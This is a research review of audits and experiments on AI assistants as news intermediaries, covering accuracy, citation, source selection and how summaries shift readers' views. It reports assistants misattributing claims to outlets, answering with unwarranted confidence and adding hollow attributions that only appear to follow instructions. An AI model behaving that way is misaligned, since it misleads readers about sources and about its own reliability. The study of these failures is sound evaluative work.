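In an answer for VRT, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that scientists had analyzed in 2024, or about 11%. Both counts appear in the source, but 219 was the number of events the scientists had recorded. According to the source, they had enough information to study only 29 of those events, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29, or 86%.

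An assistant can make news outlets appear to disagree when they don't. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian public broadcaster GPB, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not given a Nazi salute. GPB had not taken a position, but a reader who compared this answer with other coverage would think the outlets disagreed.

### A trade war with two targets

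Assistants may give different audiences different accounts of the same events. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada described Trump as having started a trade war "targeting mainly Canada and Mexico", while Perplexity's answer to VRT described the trade war as "mainly aimed at the European Union". The EBU presented these answers as a case of different users being given different facts, and suggested that future research test whether the language or location of a question affects the answer.

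The pair is weak evidence for that, because the two answers came from different assistants and were in different languages. Each broadcaster had also asked for its own sources. Canadian outlets naturally report most on tariffs against Canada, and Belgian outlets on those against the EU, so each answer may have reflected its sources faithfully. The two answers conflict in their use of "mainly", since a trade war can have many targets but only one main target.

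The example does show how an answer can pass on a national frame without the reader noticing. A Canadian who reads a Canadian newspaper knows whose perspective it takes, but an assistant's answer doesn't appear to take any country's perspective. To measure how much the choice of outlet matters, a researcher would have to ask one assistant the same question in one language, changing only the name of the broadcaster.

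### One broadcaster's sources, one broadcaster's raters

The audit asked assistants to use one broadcaster's material so that each organization could see how they treated its own journalism. This request also limits what the audit can show about conflicting coverage, because an assistant that follows it draws on fewer outlets and so encounters fewer disagreements between them. The assistants still used other sources, and the raters did not penalize them for it.

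The request may also have caused some of the errors it was meant to detect. The EBU suspects that Gemini complied with the instruction only in wording, by adding unsupported phrases such as "according to RTVE". If so, people who ask the same question without naming an outlet would see fewer of these errors. Other features of the test made it easier than real use. Many of the broadcasters block assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access than they would for an ordinary user. The organizers also had to choose the questions well in advance, which excluded many developing stories. The 45% figure could therefore be too low for questions asked on the evening of a disputed event.

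The raters worked for the organizations whose reporting they were checking, so they knew the coverage and could tell when an answer misrepresented it. They also had a stake in the outcome, because the broadcasters were campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their work, and audiences partly blame news outlets for errors in answers that cite them. The organizers hid the assistants' names from the raters and gave them written definitions, examples and video briefings. Project teams then checked that there was clear evidence for every significant issue the raters reported. This should have removed many unfair criticisms, but it would not have caught problems the raters missed.

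The broadcasters' results varied widely:

| Significant issue | Lowest rate at any broadcaster | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| On any criterion | 26% | 67% |
| Sourcing | 14% | 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 8% | 40% |
| Context | 4% | 24% |
| Opinion given as fact | 1% | 17% |
| Editorialization | 2% | 15% |

Each set contained only about 120 answers, so some variation is inevitable. If every set had a true rate of 45%, chance would give a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 120), or about 4.5 percentage points, and most of the 23 results would fall between 36% and 54%. The observed range is more than twice as wide.

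Differences in language and in the amount of material online could explain part of this, but probably not all. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, and the BBC both tested the assistants in English. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports notable flaws in 53% of the answers DW checked, whereas the BBC found significant issues in 37% of those it checked. The two broadcasters asked the assistants for different outlets' articles, and the BBC's figure includes some local questions, but stricter marking at one of them is also a likely cause. The EBU acknowledges that raters may have applied the scale differently. It doesn't report how often two journalists agreed on the same answer, which readers would need to know to separate strict raters from bad answers.

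These doubts affect the exact rates more than the main finding. Even in the most favourable set, about one answer in four had significant issues, and many of the published examples are easy to verify against their sources. But the EBU went beyond the data when it added "45% of the time" to the title of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The 45% includes accurate answers that lacked links, which do not misrepresent anything. In the full results, 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content had significant inaccuracies in the material they credited to it, which is a better measure of misrepresentation.

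The audit also didn't compare assistants with journalists, who make mistakes too. No reporter answered the same 30 questions under similar conditions for colleagues to rate blind, so it is unclear how far assistants fall short of readers' alternatives, such as a quick search or a single article.

No criterion measured conflict between sources, which is a larger gap for the question of conflicting reports. The context criterion comes closest, because raters had to consider whether an answer gave the "relevant perspectives". But a missing date and a missing side of an argument both counted as missing context, so the 14% doesn't measure how many answers concealed a dispute. An answer could also pass every criterion by faithfully giving one broadcaster's account, with a link, while other outlets reported something else. To find such answers, auditors would have to collect rival reports of each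 event and then check which of their claims the assistant included, as Huang and colleagues did with models tested outside products.

### Why 45% of answers and 82.8% of sentences can both be right

Xia and colleagues took the browser study's 82.8% sentence score as evidence that AI summaries are more accurate than "previous manual audits suggested". That score and the EBU's 45% are measures of different things, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks.

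The share of sentences that have support does not determine the share of answers that are flawed. Suppose 100 answers contain ten sentences each, and 828 of the 1,000 sentences have support. The other 172 could all fall in 18 answers or be spread across all 100, so the share of flawed answers could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. Nor does the share of flawed answers determine the share of good sentences. If 45 of the 100 answers are flawed and each has one bad sentence, 95.5% of all sentences are good. If every sentence in those 45 answers is wrong, only 55% are.

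The same goes for the 2.5% of sentences in the browser study that contradicted their article. In the example, that would be 25 sentences, and as many as a quarter of the answers could contain one. So the EBU's 20% for significant inaccuracy, though eight times as large as 2.5%, is not clearly a higher error rate.

No formula can convert one figure into the other, because the studies also used different standards. The browser study counted a sentence as unsupported if it added harmless background that was not in the article. The EBU counted only significant problems, but these included omissions and missing links, which a sentence score cannot measure.

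The assistants also had to search for their sources, and they were earlier products than the browsers. Learning which kind of summary is more reliable would require applying both scoring methods to the same texts.

### Signs of improvement, and no rerun

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give some idea of change over time. Significant issues appeared in 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 and 37% of 237 in mid-2025, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, the share that lacked context from 22% to 13%, and the share with significant inaccuracies from 31% to 25%.

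Gemini accounted for much of the improvement. Its rate of significant inaccuracy fell from 46% to 25%, and its rate of context problems from 36% to 5%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not become more accurate. The second round also used different questions, with fewer developing stories, which would have made it easier. On the other hand, the BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. The assistants probably did improve, but the 14-point drop is not a reliable measure of how much.

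Those products have since changed. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o during the audit, but OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, days before the results came out. Gemini still ran on 2.5 Flash then, but Google has since released several newer models. The EBU could not name the models behind Copilot and Perplexity, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which models their ratings apply to. The rates should not be read as estimates for the assistants of late 2026.

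When it published the audit, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another round. When the EBU called for rules on AI and news at a United Nations event in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figures from October 2025. The time required is probably one obstacle, since some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

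The AI companies do not seem to have answered the findings in detail. Reuters asked them for comment, but the version of its story in The Express Tribune (2025) contained only earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations, or false statements generated by models. Perplexity's website listed a factual accuracy of 93.9% for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the EBU had tested the default free version, so that figure does not contradict the audit.

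Newer assistants have done well on a narrower test. For Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a model wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. Six assistants with web search answered them, usually within a day of publication:

| Assistant | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
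| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These results suggest that assistants can now find most individual facts in fresh news. But each question asked for a single detail, such as a date or a location, and offered five possible answers, one of them correct. When the researchers repeated the test on one day's questions without the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average. It fell much further when questions contained a false detail, like one a user might misremember from a story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% then scored between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Assistants may be better at resisting other kinds of falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly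 debunked claims that foreign states had spread.

Over 70% of the errors occurred because the assistant retrieved the wrong source or missed the relevant content. When it found the right article, it nearly always extracted the right answer. This supports giving search as much attention as writing, at least for simple facts. The result does not apply to disputes, because an assistant can find a good article about a dispute and still need a second one.

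The scoring also treated the BBC's article as correct, so it would have marked an assistant wrong for relying on a conflicting source, even if that source was right. Accuracy was lowest for Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues traced the gap largely to assistants answering from English-language sources, which gave different details from the BBC's Hindi report. The Hindi report may usually have been the better one, but whichever was right, a user who received the answer would not have learned that the sources differed.

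Automated scoring could make repeated audits affordable. *NewsBench* (2026) evaluates AI systems' answers to questions about the news with a model judge, which its developers calibrated against expert ratings. One of its measures sorts each cited source into types such as primary, scholarly or journalistic, flags state-controlled media, and converts the result into a score from 0 to 100. It excludes answers that cite no sources, whereas the EBU counted them as significant failures. An assistant that often omitted sources, as Gemini did in 2025, could therefore score well on this measure if the sources it did cite were good. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes the method behind the benchmark, the measure of factual accuracy requires extracting and checking every claim in an answer and is still at an earlier stage of validation.

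## Audits of which outlets assistants cite and rely on

An assistant that searches the web selects its outlets before it writes, and the finished text gives little sign of what the search missed. Suppose a search about the march returns the police report and the hospital report but not the organizers'. A careful summary would include both reports' answers to who started the violence (the marchers, unclear). Its coverage would be 2/2, or 100%, of the retrieved articles, but only 2/3 of all three reports. The summary would be faithful to the retrieved articles, but it would give readers the police's side and not the organizers'.

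Outsiders can rarely see everything an assistant retrieved, so most researchers study the links in its answers. A link does not show how much of the answer came from that page, and the assistant may have read pages it did not link to.

### Matching a passage to its publisher

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took an excerpt from each of ten articles from 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The task should have been easy, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

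The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong answers, because they seldom reported that they could not find the article.

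When coverage conflicts, an assistant that can't tell which outlet published a passage can't reliably tell the reader who made which claim. The broadcasters' audit later found the same weakness in Gemini, which often credited claims to one outlet and linked to another. But the excerpt test was limited, because few people use an assistant to trace an excerpt and the researchers ran each query only once. Their choice of excerpts also guaranteed that Google's ordinary search would do well, so the test does not show how much worse the tools were than a search engine in general.

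The error rates are now a historical baseline, because AI companies have replaced most of the models tested and the Tow Center does not appear to have repeated the test. Its more recent articles for Columbia Journalism Review cover other subjects, such as AI agents, chatbots' memory of their users and, in October 2026, deals between publishers and AI companies.

### A few outlets, but different ones for each assistant

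Larger studies have since counted which outlets assistants cite when people ask ordinary questions. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analyzed 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models, collected on a website where people compare answers from competing AI search systems. The answers contained more than 366,000 citations, of which 9% were to news sources, or about one for every two answers. The three companies' models cited different outlets, but each company's news citations were concentrated on a small number of outlets, and the cited outlets leaned left.

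Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, measured visits instead of citations. They used a marketing firm's estimates of how many people reached each of 8,082 news and media sites from five assistants and from ordinary search. To measure concentration, they squared each site's share of the visits, added the squares and multiplied the sum by 10,000. Four sites with a quarter of the visits each would score 4 × 0.25² × 10,000 = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equally popular sites that would produce it.

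The table gives 2025 results for ordinary search and for the least and most concentrated assistants. The other two scores are averages, weighted by visits, of publisher ratings from the organization Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Visits sent by | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal sites | Factual reporting (0 best, 10 worst) | Slant (−10 left, +10 right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 57 | 175 | 2.50 | −0.43 |
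| Grok | 166 | 60 | 2.18 | −0.47 |
| Perplexity | 475 | 21 | 1.68 | −0.41 |

The assistants sent people to far fewer sites than search did, but to more reliable ones. Their average slant was nearly the same as search's. Even Claude, which leaned furthest left at −0.72, differed from search by only 0.29 on a 20-point scale.

Two sets of sites can have a similar average slant but very different ranges of political views. Sites rated near the center received between 53% and 66% of visits from assistants, compared with 31% from search. Search sent more of its users to sites on the left and right, which roughly cancelled out in the average. A reader who relies on an assistant may therefore see fewer partisan accounts of an event, which helps them avoid falsehoods but makes it harder to learn how each side describes the event.

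That conclusion is tentative because the data cover all kinds of questions. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of visits from assistants but only 1.7% of visits from search, so many of the assistant visits were probably unrelated to news. Some of the assistants' apparent reliability may come from the questions people ask. Visits also depend on which links people click, and an outlet can shape an answer without anyone opening its page.

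These differences in method may explain why studies disagree about political lean. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Aral and others (2026), which found that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had more low-credibility, right-leaning and centrist sources than ordinary results. Yang found a lean to the left. The studies covered different products, and a list of cited sources differs from a list of visited ones. None of them supports a general claim that AI search leans left or right.

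The most recent study, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026), tracked the assistants' searches as well as their citations. Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and hardly at all for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either and drew mainly on news, Wikipedia and polls.

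Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common, even when they answered the same question on the same day. Among news outlets, GPT used the Associated Press most, Claude used Yahoo, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the New York Times. Two people who ask different assistants about the same race may therefore get answers from almost entirely separate sources, one set focused on what the candidates promise and the other on who is ahead. Both answers could be faithful to their sources, but in Entman's terms they would define the problem differently.

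Answers may overlap more in content than in the outlets they cite. Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles, so a Yahoo link in one answer and an Associated Press link in another could lead to the same story.

Assistants tend to cite smaller outlets less. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) mentions one study in which chatbots' citations were concentrated among a small group of British publishers and another in which Copilot often bypassed Australia's regional outlets. In a local dispute, the regional paper may be the only outlet that spoke to both sides.

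### Links without names

An assistant may link to an outlet without mentioning it in the text of its answer. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four models with web search about the subjects of 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. Of the answers, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Between 1% and 16% of answers, depending on the model, mentioned the outlet that had published the article.

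When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the rate at which assistants named the outlet rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving names out is a design choice. They are probably right, although a model that repeats a name from the question might not have been able to supply it unprompted.

Among the answers that conveyed an article's distinctive reporting, 51% also diverged from the article somewhere. Bridgman and Owen point out that an answer that accurately used other outlets' reports would diverge too, so this figure is not an error rate. Where an answer diverged, the reports may have conflicted, but a reader who sees no outlet's name has no reason to suspect it.

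The study tested the companies' cheaper models through their APIs, so the rates may differ in the consumer apps. Bridgman and Owen also used Claude, one of the four models they tested, as their main AI tool throughout the project, including for work such as coding the responses.

### What happens when publishers block assistants

Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit their sites, but compliance is voluntary. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed these files from web archives and found that about 40% of the 8,082 sites they studied had blocked at least one of the five assistants by December 2025. Of the sites studied, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT, but only 271 had blocked Grok.

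Between 85% and 97% of the sites that blocked an assistant, depending on the assistant, had one of the top two ratings for factual reporting, compared with 54.5% of all sites in the study. Centrist and center-left outlets made up 75% to 92% of the blocking sites and about 52% of all sites. As these sites blocked access, the pool open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average and shifted to the political right, without any change in how the assistants ranked or summarized what remained.

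Zhou and colleagues compared sites that blocked Perplexity at different times with sites that had not, to see where readers went. A block cut a site's visits from Perplexity by 46% to 48%, and those visits went mostly to other outlets of similar size. When the traffic-weighted share of similarly sized outlets that had blocked Perplexity rose by ten percentage points, an outlet that had not blocked it gained about 52% more visits. The gain was 17% when the same rise occurred among outlets with a similar factual rating, and only 4% when it occurred among outlets with similar politics.

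If those figures are right, another large outlet usually replaces a large newspaper that leaves, but the replacement may not share its point of view. If the newspaper was one of few outlets to carry one side's account of a dispute, the answer could then omit that side. The exact percentages call for some caution because they describe one assistant and rest on estimated traffic. The calculation also used the logarithm of visits plus one, which can exaggerate or shrink percentage changes at sites with very few visits.

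Blocking an AI assistant does not fully keep an outlet's reporting out of its answers. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. Paywalls have a similar limit. In Canada, the models conveyed the distinctive reporting of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, mostly because other outlets had the same story. Bridgman and Owen think that paywalls work only when an outlet's journalism has no free substitute.

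This suggests that blocking changes which parts of a story reach the assistant. Basic facts that every outlet reports will probably still reach it under another outlet's name. An exclusive interview or an unusual interpretation of events may not, and these often distinguish one outlet's coverage from another's.

In early 2025 the Tow Center found little sign that licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher for access, solve the problem of inaccurate citation. Time had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately. But ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner Hearst also had a deal with OpenAI, and it gave no link for that one. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten articles from its partner the Texas Tribune. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few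 to estimate the effect of a deal, and the test was not designed to show whether assistants favour licensed outlets. If they do, a reader's view of a dispute would depend partly on which publishers had signed deals.

### Campaign sites that look like local newspapers

The loss of good outlets from the pool of sources matters more because others try to fill the gap. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for the American radio network NPR that unknown operators had set up sites resembling local newspapers in competitive races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT picked up these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

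Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a network of ten sites that each promoted one Democrat. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

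The answer may well be faithful to the Beacon, and McCann's plan may really be the most detailed. The answer would pass a sentence-by-sentence check. The slant comes from the choice of source, because a site that covers one candidate gives an assistant much more to say about that candidate than about the opponent. Readers would allow for this slant in something they recognized as a campaign leaflet, but here the answer reads like a neutral comparison and links to what looks like a newspaper.

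The test covered races in which these sites were active, so "about half" does not measure how often political answers in general rely on disguised sites. The difference between ChatGPT and Google's products is more informative because it suggests that better source selection can keep such sites out.

Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% contained a factual error. More than half therefore failed only on bias or source selection, so the 90% figure depends heavily on how strictly Forum AI judged those two criteria.

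### Thirty questions built on propaganda

Assistants did much better in the foreign propaganda test that Huo ran for NPR with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote two questions per narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex) all 30 questions.

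NPR checked whether each answer challenged the falsehood at the start, analyzed the claim or its source accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It rated answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) and 18 of 120 search pages (15%) failed. The 62 AI summaries above the search results also debunked most of the narratives but failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right and Bing's were mostly wrong.

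The gap between the chatbots' 7% failure rate and the search engines' 15% depends on how muddled answers are counted. If the chatbots debunked about 135 of 180 narratives and failed completely on 12, roughly 33 answers were muddled. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' rate to about 25%. NPR's choice not to do so is still defensible, because it was similarly lenient with search pages, which passed if they had a single good link among several bad ones. A more serious problem is that the search total includes Yandex. If Yandex accounted for half of the 18 search failures, the other three engines would have failed on 9 of 90 pages, or 10%, and the chatbots' lead would shrink to about 3 percentage points.

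The comparison with AI summaries is weaker still, because the search engines determined when one appeared. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so the summaries and the chatbots were not tested on the same questions. Google objected that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and that such queries are rare. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

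The AI tools cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines did, but Claude cited such sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

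The narratives may also have been easier than average. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, Abu-Fadel reports. Every narrative in the NPR test had at least a NewsGuard fact-check, though not necessarily one the chatbots could find. All the questions in the NPR test were in English. In a separate test by NewsGuard, eight of 11 chatbots were far more likely to repeat falsehoods in Mandarin than in English.

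### Rejecting a false claim and describing a real dispute

The propaganda test measured a different skill from the one needed to summarize conflicting news reports. One of its questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery, so the right reply is that Ukraine did not bomb it, and giving both accounts equal weight would be false balance. But if a reader asks why the marchers attacked the police, the right reply is that the two sides disagree about who attacked first, and giving both accounts equal weight would be good reporting.

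An assistant could do very well on the first kind of question by always siding with the most authoritative source, but the same habit would lead it to present the police account of the march as fact. OpenAI told NPR that its rules for ChatGPT call for "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". That is sound advice for questions about vaccines, but it doesn't help an assistant handle conflicting accounts of who threw the first bottle. Anthropic said that Claude should also note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. This guidance is more useful for news disputes, but NPR's scores don't measure whether assistants do this, because every question had a known answer.

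Cattan and colleagues found that the best model they tested was about twice as likely to respond appropriately to outdated or false pages as to conflicting opinions or research findings. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but it is impossible to tell from a good debunking score alone.

Many stories also move from one kind to the other as evidence comes in. NPR asked its questions in July about narratives that had begun to spread as early as December, so reporters and fact-checkers had had time to settle many of them. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its own audits test claims in the month they are spreading. Even a month is much longer than reporters have had when most people first read about an event.

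## Experiments on what summaries and source selection do to readers' beliefs

The audits and tests so far scored texts, but a flawed summary does most of its harm by changing what people believe. Some readers may discount a one-sided account, and others may draw a wrong conclusion from a summary that every checker would pass. To measure these effects, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the text is the most likely cause of any large difference between them.

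Few of these experiments have used AI summaries, and those few mostly concern health, history or opinion headlines, so applying their results to news requires some guesswork.

### A one-sided summary above balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran the experiment closest to an ordinary web search. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. A control group of 396 people saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word "AI Overview" at the top or middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same twelve results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits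 or only the harms.

The summaries contained only information that also appeared in the results, and the groups spent about the same time on the page. Each summary only repeated one side's points and placed them prominently, two of Entman's ways of making a point salient.

Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far each group's average differed from the control group's. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view of the product or practice.

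| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 (d = 0.25) | −0.398 (d = 0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.146 (d = 0.09), not significant | −0.347 (d = 0.21) |
| Policy views | +0.063 (d = 0.04), not significant | −0.340 (d = 0.23) |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random person who saw the benefit summary would have a more favorable attitude than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. The gap was wider between people who saw opposite summaries of the same twelve results, whose attitudes differed by 0.375 + 0.398 = 0.773 points on average, or about half a standard deviation.

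Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the sizes of the harm and benefit summaries' effects on any outcome. So although the harm summaries changed all three outcomes and the benefit summaries only one, the results don't show that warnings persuade people more than praise does. A summary's position on the page mattered less than whether there was one. A harm summary at the top of the page changed attitudes by 0.26 points more than one in the middle. For benefit summaries the extra effect was smaller and not significant, and position made no significant difference to intentions or policy views.

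Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. Each extra point of familiarity reduced the summaries' effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, and each extra point of general trust in AI increased it by 0.25. Neither familiarity nor trust changed the effect of harm summaries on attitudes, but harm summaries shifted intentions and policy views further among people who trusted AI more. These patterns are less certain than the main result because participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, and being persuaded by the summary might have led some of them to report more trust in AI.

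If low familiarity does make people easier to influence, they should be especially easy to influence during breaking news, when nobody is familiar with the event yet. Participants also rated the harm summaries as more useful than the benefit summaries, though they trusted both about equally. When a browser turns a hedged article into an alarming summary, as sometimes happened in the study by Xia and colleagues, some readers may prefer the alarming version.

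These numbers may not apply to news, for several reasons. Evidence can settle many health questions, and the mock pages showed four results for benefits and four for harms regardless of which the evidence favored, so some of the shift in participants' views may have been toward the truth. Participants could not click on the results, and they answered within minutes of seeing them. Every summary was also labeled as AI, so it is unclear whether participants deferred to the AI or just absorbed the longest text on the page.

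The more serious gap is that no group saw a summary of both sides, so the experiment does not show what a balanced summary would do. It does show that leaving out one side moves readers toward the other, even when the missing arguments are on the same page. People who use an assistant may see only its answer, without twelve results around it, so their views could shift further than these participants' did.

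### Accurate history with a slant

GPT-4o took sides in that experiment because the researchers told it to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested summaries that the model wrote without such instructions. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 campaign by students who wanted universities to teach the histories of ethnic minorities.

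Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read a GPT-4o summary with a default, liberal or conservative frame. For the default summaries, GPT-4o played the part of a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative ones, the researchers first gave it a set of political opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each text, participants gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

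| Text | Average opinion | d, compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default AI summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI summary | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI summary | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal summary moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about 0.2 points each. The conservative summary had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written less persuasively when the instructions went against its own leaning.

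The default summary matters most for everyday use, but its effect is the least certain of the three. It did not significantly change opinions among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further statistical analysis gave moderate support for no effect within the groups. Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound bigger than it was. The averages were 0.1 points apart and happened to fall on either side of 3.5.

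The comparison also doesn't show which text was slanted. Wikipedia's article is itself a selection of facts, and the same gap would appear if the default summary were even-handed and Wikipedia leaned slightly to the right. However, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o framed a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, in a liberal way, which makes a liberal slant in the model more likely.

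Participants in the same experiment also took a short factual quiz. Those who had read any of the AI summaries, including the slanted ones, answered more questions correctly than those who had read Wikipedia. Judged on factual recall alone, even the slanted summaries would have seemed successful. But the quiz covered only facts that appeared in all the texts, so it could not detect what people failed to learn because their version left it out.

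The most useful result for news is that accurate summaries of the same event can move opinion in opposite directions. Sentence scores like those in the browser study would not reveal this influence. But Shu and colleagues did not give GPT-4o conflicting reports to reconcile, and they tested only two events, both more than fifty years old.

### Milder wording and readers' trust

AI summaries often use calmer language than their sources. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether calmer language makes people more willing to listen to the other side, using opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American outlet. They began with twenty headlines and kept the ten that a separate group of conservatives had trusted least. A language model then replaced emotive and moralizing words with milder ones and left the rest unchanged.

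In the first experiment, 179 Republicans read all ten headlines, each in its original or its milder form. They rated how trustworthy each headline was, how far it told the whole story and how willing they were to consider its perspective. The milder wording didn't affect any of the ratings.

In a second experiment, the model changed each headline's framing as well as its wording. Conservatives gave higher ratings on all three questions, and liberals did not react badly. The contrast with the first experiment fits Fan and colleagues' distinction between lexical and informational bias. Conservatives who disliked a headline's position could presumably still recognize it when only the loaded words were removed. A browser that removes an article's angry language but keeps its choice of facts may therefore do little to win over readers on the other side.

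Higher ratings can also be a drawback, because a reader who thinks a text tells the whole story has less reason to look for another one, even if that impression is wrong. The participants rated headlines and did not say what they believed about the issues.

Feroz and Kunst also ran both experiments on six OpenAI models, each playing people with the same demographic profiles as the human participants. In the first experiment, the simulated conservatives responded clearly to the milder wording, which real conservatives had ignored. In the second, three of the models wrongly predicted that liberals would object. Testing summaries on simulated readers could therefore easily lead a company to believe it had fixed a problem that still affected its users.

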